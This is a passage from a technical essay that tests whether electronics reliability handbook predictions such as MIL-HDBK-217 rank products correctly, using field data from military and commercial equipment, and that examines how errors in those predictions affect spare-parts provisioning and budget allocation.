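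*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested whether this happens with real hazards. The researchers used 12 infections transmitted by blood transfusion, with Canadian data on frequency and their own judgments of severity. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, the kind of relationship Cox had warned about. The matrix still put the infections in the right broad order, although risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. The real infections were a fairly easy test because their calculated risks ranged from about 0.003 to 90, and even a crude method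 can usually separate risks that far apart.

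## Tests of the numbers in comparing designs

The best-known test of handbook predictions on rival products involved nine vendors' candidates for SINCGARS, a combat radio, which the US Army tested in 1987. The candidates were "nondevelopmental", meaning that vendors offered existing radios instead of designing new ones for the Army. The longest MTBF in the test was 135 times the shortest, so this should have been a fairly easy test of the predictions, like the one on blood infections.

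### Nine vendors' radios

Peter and colleagues give the following results, which they credit to a 1993 article by Cushing and co-authors. The last column is the observed MTBF divided by the predicted MTBF.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Measured-to-predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 1.17 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 0.41 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 0.19 |
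| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 3.00 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 0.31 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 0.03 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 1.18 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 0.06 |
| A | 811 | 98 | 0.12 |

The rank correlation between the predicted and observed MTBFs is about 0.54. D and E have the same prediction, and the predictions put 24 (69%) of the other 35 pairs in the right order. A buyer who chose the radio with the best prediction would have bought radio I, the second most reliable. A buyer who shortlisted the four best predictions would have avoided all three radios with MTBFs under 100 hours, but would also have dropped C, the third most reliable.

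Peter and colleagues judge the same table more harshly. They point out that F did better than G, H and I, which all had better predictions, and that E did worse than the four radios listed below or level with it. These are serious errors in the predictions, which still did somewhat better than chance in this version of the data.

Jais, Werner and Das (2013), in *Reliability Predictions*, published a different version of the table for the same test, in which the rank correlation is about 0. Das co-wrote both publications. The percentage errors that Peter and colleagues list agree with their MTBFs, so their arithmetic is sound, but this doesn't rule out that someone copied the MTBFs incorrectly. It is unclear which version is right.

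Even with the correct table, nine radios are too few to show whether predictions rank radios well. A rank correlation of 0.54 from nine items is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0 with one from about −0.7 to 0.7. The observed MTBFs are also uncertain. Peter and colleagues do not report how many failures each one is based on, and the more reliable radios may have failed only a few times. An MTBF estimated from four failures, for example, is compatible with a true MTBF between about 0.4 and 3.7 times the estimate.

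The test tells us more about the size of the errors. In the version above, the predicted MTBFs were typically 3.4 times too high. Dividing them all by 3.4 would remove that shared error, but the predictions would still typically be off by a factor of 4.7, which includes luck in the test. With specific errors that large, the ordering formula from the previous section gives only a 62% chance of picking the better of two radios when one fails twice as often as the other.

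The radios were existing products, and the predictions did not help buyers identify the ones with fixable faults. This holds even if, as a defender could object, the handbook is meant for mature designs and a radio failing every 51 hours probably had a fault its vendor could fix. D and E both had a predicted MTBF of exactly 2,000 hours, which looks more like a target than a total calculated from a parts list. In the test, D's MTBF was 12 times E's.

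### Fifteen unlike systems

The Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, which evaluates equipment, later surveyed agencies across the Department of Defense. Jais and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Activity, asked for predicted MTBFs and for the MTBFs that systems had achieved in tests or in the field. The replies covered communications devices, missile launchers, aviation training systems and other equipment. The researchers kept only predictions made purely with MIL-HDBK-217 or its descendants, which left 15 systems.

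The predicted MTBFs were all too optimistic, ranging from 1.2 to 218 times the MTBFs the systems achieved. Jais and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation and found no support for using the predictions to compare systems.

That is evidence against ranking ability, but it is not strong. At the usual 5% significance level, a study of 15 systems would miss a true rank correlation of 0.5 about half the time. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since it includes only systems whose agencies had both numbers and sent them. Programs for such different systems also probably define failure differently. If one program counts every fault and another counts only faults that end a mission, their achieved MTBFs are not comparable, and even perfect predictions could appear to rank the systems badly.

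The mixture should have helped the predictions in another way, because a missile launcher and a small communications device may have very different failure rates, which makes them easier to rank. If the predictions couldn't rank such a mixture, they would probably do worse on close competitors made under similar conditions, unless the predictions for those competitors shared much more of their error. But a buyer never has to choose between a missile launcher and a training system, so the survey did not test the use defenders had in mind.

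The spread of the errors is again more informative than the rank correlation. The largest achieved-to-predicted ratio was about 180 times the smallest. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution on a log scale, that spread across 15 systems suggests specific errors of about a factor of 4.5, close to the 4.7 for the radios. No single correction factor could fix these predictions. Dividing every prediction by 218 would correct the worst one but make the best one too pessimistic by a factor of about 180.

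### Products of the same kind

An Air Force study suggests why comparing similar products might work better. Bellinger, Pittler and Shelton (1968), in *Reliability Prediction and Demonstration for Ground Electronic Equipment*, studied 37 pieces of equipment that the Air Force operated at fixed ground sites. The equipment included radars, receivers, displays and computers. The designs dated from 1959 to 1967 and used parts ranging from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The researchers made new reliability predictions, mainly with the 1967 handbook of the Air Force laboratory that later took over MIL-HDBK-217, and compared the predictions with field records.

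Bellinger and colleagues found that groups of equipment with a similar function or design approach had their own ranges of prediction accuracy. The Air Force reviewer who evaluated the study concluded that digital and analog equipment needed separate prediction techniques. An error common to all digital equipment doesn't affect the ranking of two digital designs, but it can reverse the ranking of a digital design and an analog one. If a method overstated failure rates by a factor of four for digital equipment and two for analog equipment, a digital design predicted at 400 FIT would fail at 100 FIT, and an analog design predicted at 300 FIT would fail at 150 FIT. A buyer relying on the predictions would then choose the analog design, which is less reliable.

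The same pattern appears in a table that Peter and colleagues compiled from several studies of commercial electronics. It covers 14 products, and their measured MTBFs range from 0.54 to 12.2 times the predicted ones. For nine of the products, the table includes the MTBFs themselves:

| Product | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Measured MTBF (hours) | Measured-to-predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed air control | 44,000 | 28,261 | 0.64 |
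| Aircraft processor board | 20,450 | 243,902 | 11.9 |
| Audio selector | 12,400 | 6,706 | 0.54 |
| PW2000 engine control | 10,889 | 42,000 | 3.9 |
| Spoiler control | 8,800 | 62,979 | 7.2 |
| JT9D engine control | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4.0 |
| Office workstation | 7,800 | 92,000 | 11.8 |
| Yaw damper | 4,600 | 55,993 | 12.2 |
| PC server | 2,070 | 15,600 | 7.5 |

Across these nine products, the rank correlation between predicted and measured MTBF is exactly 0. The audio selector's predicted MTBF was 2.7 times that of the yaw damper, but the yaw damper lasted more than eight times as long between failures.

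The result is very different for the two most similar products, the electronic controls of the PW2000 and JT9D jet engines. Their predicted MTBFs were too low by about a factor of four, but they were in the right order and in nearly the right ratio. The PW2000 control's MTBF was predicted to be 1.36 times the JT9D control's, and the measured ratio was 1.31. The two office computers were also in the right order, although the predictions understated the difference between them. The workstation's MTBF was predicted to be 3.8 times the server's and was actually 5.9 times. Defenders expect predictions to behave this way, but two pairs are weak evidence, because guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

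The other five products in the table are computer hardware from a 1994 study by Wood and Elerath, who applied the telephone industry's handbook, then called Bellcore, to one company's products. The ratios are 2.0 for a disk drive, 2.5 for a processor board and for a controller board, 3.5 for a power supply and 5.0 for a memory board. These ratios may be inverted. Peter and colleagues' table implies that the hardware lasted longer between failures than predicted, but their text states that Wood and Elerath measured MTBFs considerably lower than the predictions. The text is also unreliable on a related point, since it describes the measured MTBFs of the office computers as three orders of magnitude above the predictions, whereas the table gives ratios of 7.5 and 11.8.

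The direction of the error doesn't matter for ranking, because the largest error was 2.5 times the smallest whether the predictions were two to five times too low or too high. If one of these products had a predicted MTBF more than 2.5 times as long as another's, its measured MTBF must also have been longer.

The next table compares the spread of the errors in the three sets of products. The last two columns show the chance of ranking two products correctly if their true failure rates differ by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

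| Products | Number | Largest ratio ÷ smallest | Typical specific error | Correct order, 1.5 times | Correct order, 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINCGARS radios, first version | 9 | 118 | factor of 4.7 | 57% | 62% |
| All the commercial products | 14 | 23 | factor of 2.7 | 61% | 69% |
| Wood and Elerath's hardware | 5 | 2.5 | factor of 1.4 | 79% | 91% |

Predictions seem to work better within one company's products, as one would expect, because the same company designs the products, records the failures and decides what counts as a failure. Its customers are also likely to use the products in similar conditions. But there are only five products, and their typical specific error could plausibly be as large as a factor of 2.8, no better than in the mixed group. A disk drive and a power supply also aren't competing designs, so the result, if it holds up, mainly supports using predictions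 to find which parts of one company's computer fail most often.

A company with such records could also measure the average error in its predictions and correct for it. The predictions for Wood and Elerath's hardware were off by about a factor of three on average. With that error corrected, each of the five predictions would be within a factor of 1.7 of the measured value.

A less accurate handbook can have more consistent errors. Peter and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Oh and co-authors that used two handbooks to predict MTBFs for cooling fans and their control systems. The errors were 469% to 663% with MIL-HDBK-217 and 70% to 300% with Telcordia SR-332, Bellcore's successor. If a 100% error means that the predicted MTBF was twice the real one, then MIL-HDBK-217 was too high by a factor of 5.7 to 7.6, and SR-332 by a factor of 1.7 to 4. SR-332 was more accurate, but its largest factor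 was 2.4 times its smallest, compared with 1.3 times for MIL-HDBK-217. If these ranges come from different fans, MIL-HDBK-217 would have been the safer method for ranking them.

### Cooling a board to improve its prediction

Comparing versions of one design should be easier still, since most of the design stays the same. Different handbooks also tend to agree on whether some changes raise or lower the predicted failure rate. Peter and colleagues cite a 1986 comparison by Spencer, in which four handbooks all predicted higher failure rates for more complex memory modules. That agreement is weak evidence, though, because three of the handbooks derive from the fourth, MIL-HDBK-217.

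Temperature is the change that the handbook treats in most detail. For many parts, the temperature factor follows the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use to describe how heat speeds up reactions:

πT = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/298 − 1/T)]

T is the part's temperature in kelvins, and 298 K is 25°C. Ea is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the failure rate depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Kosinski and colleagues use an activation energy of 0.08 electronvolts for a chip resistor. At 47°C, or 320 K, the factor is 1.24, so the resistor's predicted failure rate is 24% higher than at 25°C. They use 0.35 electronvolts for a ceramic capacitor, so its predicted failure rate rises much faster with temperature.

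Suppose a designer cools the parts on the 900 FIT board from the first section from 60°C to 40°C. The predicted failure rate falls by 16% for resistors and 54% for capacitors. The factor for the silicon die in a digital chip also corresponds to an activation energy of 0.35, so its rate falls by 54% too, but the rate for the chip's package does not depend on temperature. If half of the chips' failure rate comes from the die, the prediction changes like this:

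| Parts | At 60°C | At 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| 40 resistors | 200 FIT | 167 FIT |
| 20 capacitors | 200 FIT | 92 FIT |
| 10 chips, die | 250 FIT | 115 FIT |
| 10 chips, package | 250 FIT | 250 FIT |
| Total | 900 FIT | 624 FIT |

The predicted failure rate falls by 31%, so the MTBF rises by 44%. The size of that improvement is uncertain because it depends on the activation energies. In the examples that Kosinski and colleagues collected, chip makers usually assume 0.70 electronvolts when they convert high-temperature test results to normal temperatures. With that value, cooling would reduce the die's failure rate by 79% instead of 54%.

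More fundamentally, the handbook ignores temperature cycles, so it will rate the cooler version as more reliable however the designer cools it. Peter and colleagues argue that reliability often depends more on these cycles than on steady temperature. If parts cause 22% of failures, as in Denson's survey, 31% fewer part failures would reduce total failures by only 7%. The cooler board would then fail more often overall if the cooling system increased failures from all other causes by more than about 9%, even though the handbook would still predict a 44% longer MTBF.

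Mechanical changes may have no effect on the prediction. A board held by four screws gets the same prediction as one held by six, even though the board with four may bend more when it vibrates and strain its solder joints. The environment factor covers broad settings, such as a fixed site on the ground, and has no separate inputs for vibration or bending. Electronics Cooling describes a fault at Westinghouse in which a wire rubbed against the package as some radio-frequency amplifiers heated and cooled, until its insulation wore through and caused a short circuit. Rerouting the wire could have fixed the problem, but it would not have changed the parts list or the stress on any part, so both versions would have had the same handbook prediction.

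The best-known story about cooling electronics to improve a reliability prediction is Michael Pecht's account of the Comanche helicopter in Electronics Cooling. Jais and colleagues extend the story to the F-22 fighter, citing Pecht's article, but it supports only part of their account. Pecht wrote that handbook targets also led designers to limit chip temperatures in the F-22, to 60°C, but he described the extreme cooling and harmful temperature cycles only for the Comanche.

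Pecht quoted Boeing as saying that the assumed link between chip temperature and reliability "lacks solid foundational data". He also reported that both programs made slight changes, apparently to the designs, when the problems surfaced, but could not recover the cost of the delays.

### One circuit card, two sets of numbers

Kosinski and colleagues provide a more detailed comparison, though it compares one set of predictions with another and not with failures in the field. They invented a circuit card with about 100 parts for a satellite in low orbit and estimated its failure rate twice. MIL-HDBK-217 gave about 20,800 FIT. Their updated estimate, which uses manufacturers' test data, newer handbooks and corrected quality factors, was about 190 FIT. These are the largest contributors in either estimate, along with a second group of capacitors:

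| Parts | Handbook (FIT) | Updated (FIT) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 USB bridge chips | 19,190 | 104 |
| 10 switching transistors | 640 | 8.0 |
| 8 capacitors, automotive grade | 280 | 2.8 |
| 1 memory chip | 225 | 22.5 |
| 1 power inductor | 198 | 0.7 |
| 1 transformer | 62 | 20.7 |
| 5 capacitors, commercial grade | 25.5 | 8.5 |

The USB bridge chips rank first under both methods, even though the estimate for them fell by a factor of 185, so a designer who only wanted to know which part to investigate would have reached the same answer with either. The handbook's complexity tables did not go up to the 200,000 logic gates assumed for each chip, so Kosinski and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and got about 4,800 FIT per chip, which they called ridiculous. They then phoned the manufacturer, whose tests implied 31 FIT, or 26 after adjusting for conditions in space.

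The methods disagree more about the rest of the card. In the handbook version, the USB chips make up 92% of the card's total failure rate. Halving the failure rate of every other part would lower the total by only 4%, so a designer could reasonably conclude that only the USB chips were worth improving. In the updated version, the same change would lower the total by 23%.

The handbook rates the group of automotive-grade capacitors as 11 times worse than the commercial-grade group, while the updated estimate rates it as three times better. Most of the change comes from the quality factor, which the updated method sets at 0.1 for capacitors of "enhanced pedigree" and 1 for those of "known pedigree". Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are subjective. They put the automotive-grade capacitors in the "enhanced" category because those had passed an automotive qualification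 standard. The reversal depends on that judgment, because with both groups in the "known" category, the automotive-grade group would have had 28 FIT and still ranked worse.

The agreement about the USB chips is also weaker than it looks. For nine of the card's ten chip types, the handbook figure is exactly ten times the updated one, so Kosinski and colleagues probably didn't calculate it from the handbook's chip equation. One of the nine, a large programmable processor, is listed at 45 FIT, less than 1% of the rate for a much simpler USB bridge. The equation could hardly produce that result, because its failure rate grows with complexity. Using the equation would probably have given a total well above 20,800 FIT, and the USB chips might not have ranked first.

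Without those nine chip types, the rank correlation between the two estimates is about 0.8 across the remaining 23 groups of parts. However, more than half of the updated figures for these groups come from the handbook's own equations with a few factors changed, so the two estimates are bound to agree somewhat. The handbook figures also range from 0.06 to 19,190 FIT, and such a wide range makes a high rank correlation easier to achieve. The summary table also contains some errors. For the military-grade capacitors, the worked example gives 0.60 FIT by the handbook and 0.53 after updating, but the table has these two figures swapped.

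Nor can the updated figures serve as the right answer. Many come from tests in which no chip failed. In that case, Kosinski and colleagues use the failure rate at which there would have been a 40% chance of seeing no failures:

estimated failure rate = −ln(0.4) / test hours = 0.916 / test hours

The hours include an adjustment for the high temperature of the test. A timing chip with 6.3 billion hours and no failures gets 0.145 FIT, while the programmable processor, with about 83 million hours and no failures, gets 11 FIT. The processor looks 76 times worse only because its manufacturer tested it for fewer hours. These tests provide no evidence that the processor is less reliable than a simple timing chip, though it may well be.

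The estimate for the transformer is even less certain. The designers had not yet chosen a specific part, so Kosinski and colleagues used seven database records for similar transformers, with failure rates from 23 to 17,483 FIT. They combined these into a single rate of 12 FIT before adjusting it for space. The transformer is the third-largest contributor in the updated estimate, but its rank could easily change once the designers choose a part.

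Only one of the 32 groups of parts on the card, a type of connector, has an updated failure rate based on hardware in orbit. These connectors ran for more than two billion hours on GPS satellites without failing. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that a future study compare both kinds of prediction with the actual record of a satellite program that has been in orbit for some time.

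## Spare parts and support costs

A buyer of new equipment usually has to order spare parts with it, before any of the equipment has failed in service. Military planners call this *initial provisioning*. Parts can take months or years to make and suppliers close production lines, so a buyer who waits for field data may have no spares when the first failures come. The failure rate used at that stage is often a prediction. NSWC Crane's *MIL-HDBK-217 Revision Status* (2008), a briefing from the Navy center that took over the handbook in 2001, lists deciding how many spares to buy as one of the few basic reasons for doing reliability work.

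### How many spares to buy

The calculation starts with the expected number of failures:

expected demand = (number of units × operating hours per unit) / MTBF

If failures are independent and happen at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected demand of m, the chance of exactly x failures is:

P(x) = m^x × e^(−m) / x!

The planner adds up P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on until the total reaches the chosen level of protection, such as 95%. The last x in the sum is the number of spares to buy, assuming each failure uses one spare.

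Suppose 50 units will each run for 2,000 hours before anyone can order more spares, and the predicted MTBF is 10,000 hours. The units will run for a total of 100,000 hours, so the expected demand is 10 spares. Ten spares would be enough only 58% of the time. Fourteen would be enough 92% of the time and 15 would be enough 95% of the time, so the planner buys 15. The next table shows how those 15 spares would do if the prediction were wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

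| True MTBF (hours) | Expected demand | Chance that 15 spares are enough | Spares needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 25 | 2% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 95% | 15 |
| 25,000 | 4 | over 99.99% | 8 |

The defense that predictions are good for relative uses doesn't support using them to plan spares. A planner who knows only that one radio will fail more often than another can't work out whether to buy 8 spares or 33. An error shared by every item in the warehouse doesn't change their ranking, but it makes every stock level wrong.

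Quanterion's *System Spares*, an article by a company that makes reliability software, warns that the Poisson formula needs the true MTBF, the value that testing an infinite number of units forever would give. It describes a customer who had to support a system for three years and planned to buy three spare transmitters because the transmitter's MTBF was one year. Quanterion calculated that three spares gave only 42% confidence and that 90% would take six. Those figures are the chances of having fewer failures than spares, which would leave at least one spare unused. Three spares have a 65% chance of covering all the failures, and five are enough for 90%.

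Errors in the two directions do not cost the same. The *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* covers cases such as a Navy ship that has to carry all its spares for a cruise. It calculates the cost of a stock level as:

total cost = (holding cost × expected surplus) + (shortage cost × expected shortage)

By this formula, 95% protection is the cheapest choice if a missing part costs 19 times as much as a leftover one. Suppose a missing part costs $19,000 and a leftover one $1,000, and the planner buys 15 spares for a predicted demand of 10. If the true expected demand is 4, the cost is about $11,000, compared with about $5,000 for the right stock of 8. If it is 25, the cost is about $190,000, compared with about $11,000 for the right stock of 33. The prediction is off by a factor of 2.5 in both cases, but the underestimate adds nearly 30 times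 as much cost as the overestimate.

A pessimistic handbook is therefore much safer for stocking spares than an optimistic one. Economou thought handbook predictions for commercial products were usually pessimistic, but all 15 military systems in the Army survey fell short of their predicted MTBFs. Economou also warned that if a product stays in service for ten years, surplus spares bought early might pass their shelf life before the equipment starts to wear out and needs them.

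### Dividing a fixed budget

Relative accuracy looks more useful when the total budget is fixed and the planner only has to decide which parts to spend it on. The standard method comes from Craig Sherbrooke of RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. *METRIC* (Sherbrooke, 1966) deals with expensive parts that the Air Force repairs and reuses, of which it then held about $5 billion worth. Because these parts return to stock after repair, the stock only has to cover failures that happen while other parts are being repaired or shipped.

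Sherbrooke measured a shortage by *backorders*, the number of parts that bases are waiting for at a given moment. With s spares, the expected number is:

B(s) = sum over all x greater than s of (x − s) × P(x)

P(x) is the chance that x units are in repair or on their way. Buying one more spare reduces expected backorders by the chance that x is greater than s, the number of spares already owned, and this reduction shrinks with each spare bought. In *marginal allocation*, the planner divides the reduction by the part's price, buys whichever part gives the largest reduction per dollar, and repeats until the money runs out. METRIC also divides each part's stock between a central depot and the bases it supplies.

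A simple case shows how errors in predicted demand affect the split of spares between parts. Suppose parts A and B cost the same, neither is repaired, and the budget covers 20 spares in total. The table gives the split that marginal allocation would choose from the predicted demands, the best split for the true demands, and the expected number of unmet demands under each split.

| Error | Predicted demand, A and B | True demand, A and B | Chosen split | Best split | Unmet, chosen split | Unmet, best split |
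|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 14 + 6 | 14 + 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shared, too low | 10 and 4 | 25 and 10 | 14 + 6 | 16 + 4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Shared, too high | 25 and 10 | 10 and 4 | 16 + 4 | 14 + 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Specific, B too low | 10 and 4 | 10 and 10 | 14 + 6 | 10 + 10 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Specific, B too high | 10 and 10 | 10 and 4 | 10 + 10 | 14 + 6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

A shared error of 2.5 moves two spares from one part to the other, while a specific error of the same size moves four. The defense therefore works better for dividing spares between parts than for setting stock levels, but not as well as for ranking. A shared error doesn't cancel because the value of the next spare depends on how demand compares with the stock already bought. When stock is plentiful, the part with lower demand needs a larger safety margin relative to its demand, and a planner who expects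 far too many failures won't provide it.

In the second row, the split is almost perfect, but the planner expected 0.4 unmet demands and got about 15, because 20 spares could not cover 35 failures. Marginal allocation can spend a budget sensibly without showing that the budget is far too small.

In practice, prices also make the split less sensitive to bad failure rates, because they vary enormously and the planner knows them fairly well. Sherbrooke ran METRIC on 652 F-111 aircraft parts, using real prices and real initial demand estimates but inventing the other inputs. A $29 part with an expected demand of 0.91 in six months at a medium-sized base got 17 spares, while a $110,500 part with an expected demand of 3.29 got none. Even a tenfold error in either demand would hardly matter next to a price ratio of nearly 4,000.

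### Whether early estimates ranked the parts

Sherbrooke also reproduced data that his colleague McGlothlin collected on initial demand estimates for 12 groups of parts from seven weapon systems. Engineers made these estimates for all kinds of parts, including pieces of airframe, so the data don't test MIL-HDBK-217 itself. But they were the estimates the Air Force used for this purpose. The table shows five of the groups, with each group's total demands per 1,000 flying hours. The last column shows the correlation between estimated and observed demand across the individual parts.

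| Group | Estimated | Observed | Estimated ÷ observed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-106 fighter | 182.4 | 234.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| B-66 bomber | 72.6 | 57.6 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| C-133 transport, non-airframe | 48.8 | 21.6 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| F-105 fighter, non-airframe, second group | 129.1 | 44.8 | 2.9 | −0.09 |
| C-133 transport, airframe | 22.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 0.35 |

The total for the F-106 was among the most accurate of the 12, probably because the aircraft closely resembled the earlier F-102. Yet the estimates for its individual parts had essentially no relation to how often those parts were needed. The 51 parts had over 8,000 demands between them, too many for chance to explain the mismatch. For the C-133's non-airframe parts, the total was more than double the actual figure, but the estimates were much better at telling high-demand parts from low-demand ones, so they would have been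 more useful to a planner dividing a budget.

Most of the groups were more like the F-106. The median correlation was about 0.15, and only three of the 12 were above 0.5. These correlations may depend heavily on a few parts with very high demand, and rank correlations could differ. Still, they give little support to the idea that early estimates were useful for comparisons even though they got the levels wrong.

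Estimates were too high in 11 of the 12 groups. Sherbrooke suspected that the engineers weren't estimating average demand. Since running out is worse than having too many, they probably gave a larger number that demand was unlikely to exceed. METRIC could calculate the average bias for a group and multiply every estimate in it by the same correction. That removes the shared error but doesn't improve a correlation of 0.01.

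### Correcting a prediction with an earlier product

The best reply is that a company can correct the prediction for a new product with the field record of its last one. Economou gave the example of a telecommunications product with a predicted failure rate of 5% a year and an actual rate of about 2% over two years. The prediction was 2.5 times too high, so he proposed dividing the prediction for its successor by 2.5. He reported that this technique had been 80% to 100% accurate in the past.

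If that result is typical, it largely justifies using handbook predictions to plan spares. But Economou didn't say how many products it covered or how he defined accuracy. The 5% and 2% describe a "typical" product that he built from several companies' records, and he altered the figures to protect confidential data.

He also removed returned units in which technicians found no defect, along with customer errors, shipping damage and the occasional bad batch of parts. Removing them makes sense for judging a reliability model but is wrong for stocking spares, because a technician who replaces a working unit still takes a spare off the shelf. Suppose 2% of units fail each year and customers send back another 1% that turn out to be fine. Demand for spares is then 3% of units a year, and the right correction factor is 1.7 instead of 2.5.

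Even a fairly accurate correction leaves a noticeable risk of running out of spares. If the corrected prediction gives an expected demand of 10 and the true figure is 12, the chance that 15 spares will be enough falls from 95% to 84%. If the true figure is 14, the chance falls to 67%. That last error is similar to the typical error that remained after correction for Wood and Elerath's computer hardware.

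Corrections can also make a prediction worse. Karaköse, Çağlar and colleagues (2024), in *MTBF Analysis of Systems in Defense Industry*, compared predictions with field records for two systems made by ASELSAN, a Turkish defense company that uses predicted MTBFs to plan spares. The MIL-HDBK-217 predictions were 3,208 hours for the first system and 10,806 for the second. Field data from 2018 to 2023, covering 190 and 150 failures, gave MTBFs of 14,452 and 19,998 hours. Karaköse and colleagues suggested looking for a correction factor, but the first system needs a factor of 4.5 and the second a factor of 1.9. Applying the first system's factor to the second would have given an MTBF of about 48,700 hours, which is 2.4 times too high. The uncorrected prediction was 1.9 times too low. Overestimating MTBF is also more dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads to too few spares.

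Correcting a published MTBF also requires knowing where it came from. NSWC Crane reported a survey of 1,900 off-the-shelf items, of which 1,378 had a published MTBF. The researchers couldn't trace the source of 941 of those, about two thirds. A buyer can't apply a correction factor for MIL-HDBK-217 to an MTBF that might have come from another handbook, a life test or a marketing estimate.

### Updating the estimate as failures arrive

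Once the equipment is in service, planners can use its failures to correct the prediction. McGlothlin and Bean (1961), in *Application of the Bayes Technique to Spare-Parts Demand Prediction*, recommended averaging the initial estimate and the observed demand, weighting each by its likely accuracy, so that even a few months of data would affect the estimate. They argued against waiting until experience was "extensive" and then replacing the initial estimate with the observed demand.

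Bayes' theorem gives the weights. Sherbrooke represented uncertainty about average demand with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. If demand is Poisson, this is the same as treating the prediction as a imaginary failures in b imaginary hours, and updating becomes simple addition:

updated failure rate = (a + observed failures) / (b + observed hours)

Suppose the planner for the earlier fleet, which had a predicted MTBF of 10,000 hours and a true MTBF of 4,000, counts the prediction as 4 failures in 40,000 hours. A quarter of the way through the period, the fleet has run for 25,000 hours and had about 6 failures. Adding these to the prediction gives 10 failures in 65,000 hours, or an MTBF of 6,500 hours. The planner now expects about 12 more failures but has only 9 spares left, and so needs to order more. A planner who trusted the prediction less,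 and counted it as 1 failure in 10,000 hours, would already estimate an MTBF of 5,000 hours.

The method also helps before any failures occur, because it makes the planner state how uncertain the prediction is. In Sherbrooke's example, with two spares and an expected demand of 1, expected backorders are 0.10. If the true average demand is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the mean is still 1, but expected backorders rise to 0.15. A planner who treats the prediction as exact will therefore buy too few spares, even if the prediction is right on average.

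Planners must judge how much weight to give the prediction, but their choice may not affect purchases much. One F-111 part in Sherbrooke's test had an initial estimate of 9.12 demands in six months and an assumed record of only one. The updated estimate was 3.88 or 5.84, depending on how much he trusted the initial one. When he divided $18.3 million among all 652 parts, the two assumptions gave this part stocks that differed by only two units. Across the whole set, the wrong assumption about uncertainty raised backorders by about 9%, and by about 15% with a budget nearly twice as large. These tests varied Sherbrooke's trust in the estimates, so they don't show what happens when the estimates are badly wrong.

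Other researchers have tried updating on real equipment. In a case study of three types of circuit packs, *Inventory control of spare parts using a Bayesian approach* combined initial estimates with the failure history of similar items to set the starting distributions. *A Bayesian approach to demand forecasting* used data from an aircraft program to compare updating with expert judgment and a traditional statistical forecast. In simulations, updating did best at filling requests for parts from stock.

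Updating only helps if new spares can arrive in time. Quanterion suggested buying enough spares to last until more could be delivered, then monitoring the inventory. For the transmitter, that meant two spares for the first three months instead of six for three years. However, this customer had to have every spare built within the first year because components might become obsolete. At an MTBF of one year, the customer would expect one failure by then. Even if the true MTBF were only six months, there would be a 41% chance of at most one failure, so the customer would probably have to place the final order with little more to go on than the original estimate.

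### What wrong estimates have cost

The clearest public example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) examined the Marine Corps' first Osprey deployments to Iraq. The Marines sent 12 aircraft with enough spare parts for 36. They used only about 13% of those parts in the first deployment and still ran short of others.

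Thirteen components accounted for more than half of the spares that were out of stock when requested. On average, these components lasted less than 30% as long as predicted. Two fairings on the rotor blades lasted 1% of the predicted time, a backup flight instrument 4%, a lighting control unit 5% and an intercom control 31%. Tripling the stock of every part works if all the predicted lifetimes are too high by the same factor, up to three. It is not enough for a part that fails 100 times as often as predicted, and it adds spares of other parts that nobody needs.

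Mechanics took parts from other V-22s, including aircraft in the United States and on the production line. Aircraft in the three squadrons in Iraq were ready to fly at least one kind of mission 68%, 57% and 61% of the time, against a requirement of 82%. Unreliable parts also needed more maintenance than planned, and a flight hour cost over $11,000, more than double the target.

The V-22 doesn't show how well predictions perform in general, because GAO chose these 13 parts for the trouble they caused. Several are mechanical, and GAO doesn't say how their predicted lives were calculated. Bad predictions also didn't cause all the shortages. One actuator lasted 107% of its predicted life, but squadrons still waited an average of 30 days for a replacement, which suggests a supply problem. The 13% figure is also hard to interpret, since a sensible stock includes many parts that will probably never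 be used.

The sums are larger for the F-35 fighter. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. The program office attributed its parts shortages partly to years of underestimating how many spares the fleet would need. It now wants about $7.3 billion more than planned for spares and repair materials through 2031. GAO doesn't separate the effect of wrong failure rates from the many other causes, which include slow repairs, corrosion and the practice of buying aircraft before funding their support.

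Older audits found errors in both directions. In GAO's *Air Force Inventory* (2001), managers most often blamed shortages on demand for spares that exceeded forecasts and on repair delays. In GAO's *Defense Inventory* (2003), managers often traced surplus parts to stock built up for new programs or aircraft upgrades. Having a demand history doesn't guarantee good forecasts. ExecutiveGov's *DOD IG Report Calls for In-Depth Review of Military Services' Spare Parts* describes an audit that found the Army's forecasts of the parts its repair depots would need were only 20% accurate in fiscal 2021. The Army overstated some needs by more than $200 million and ordered $148 million worth of parts that it hadn't forecast.

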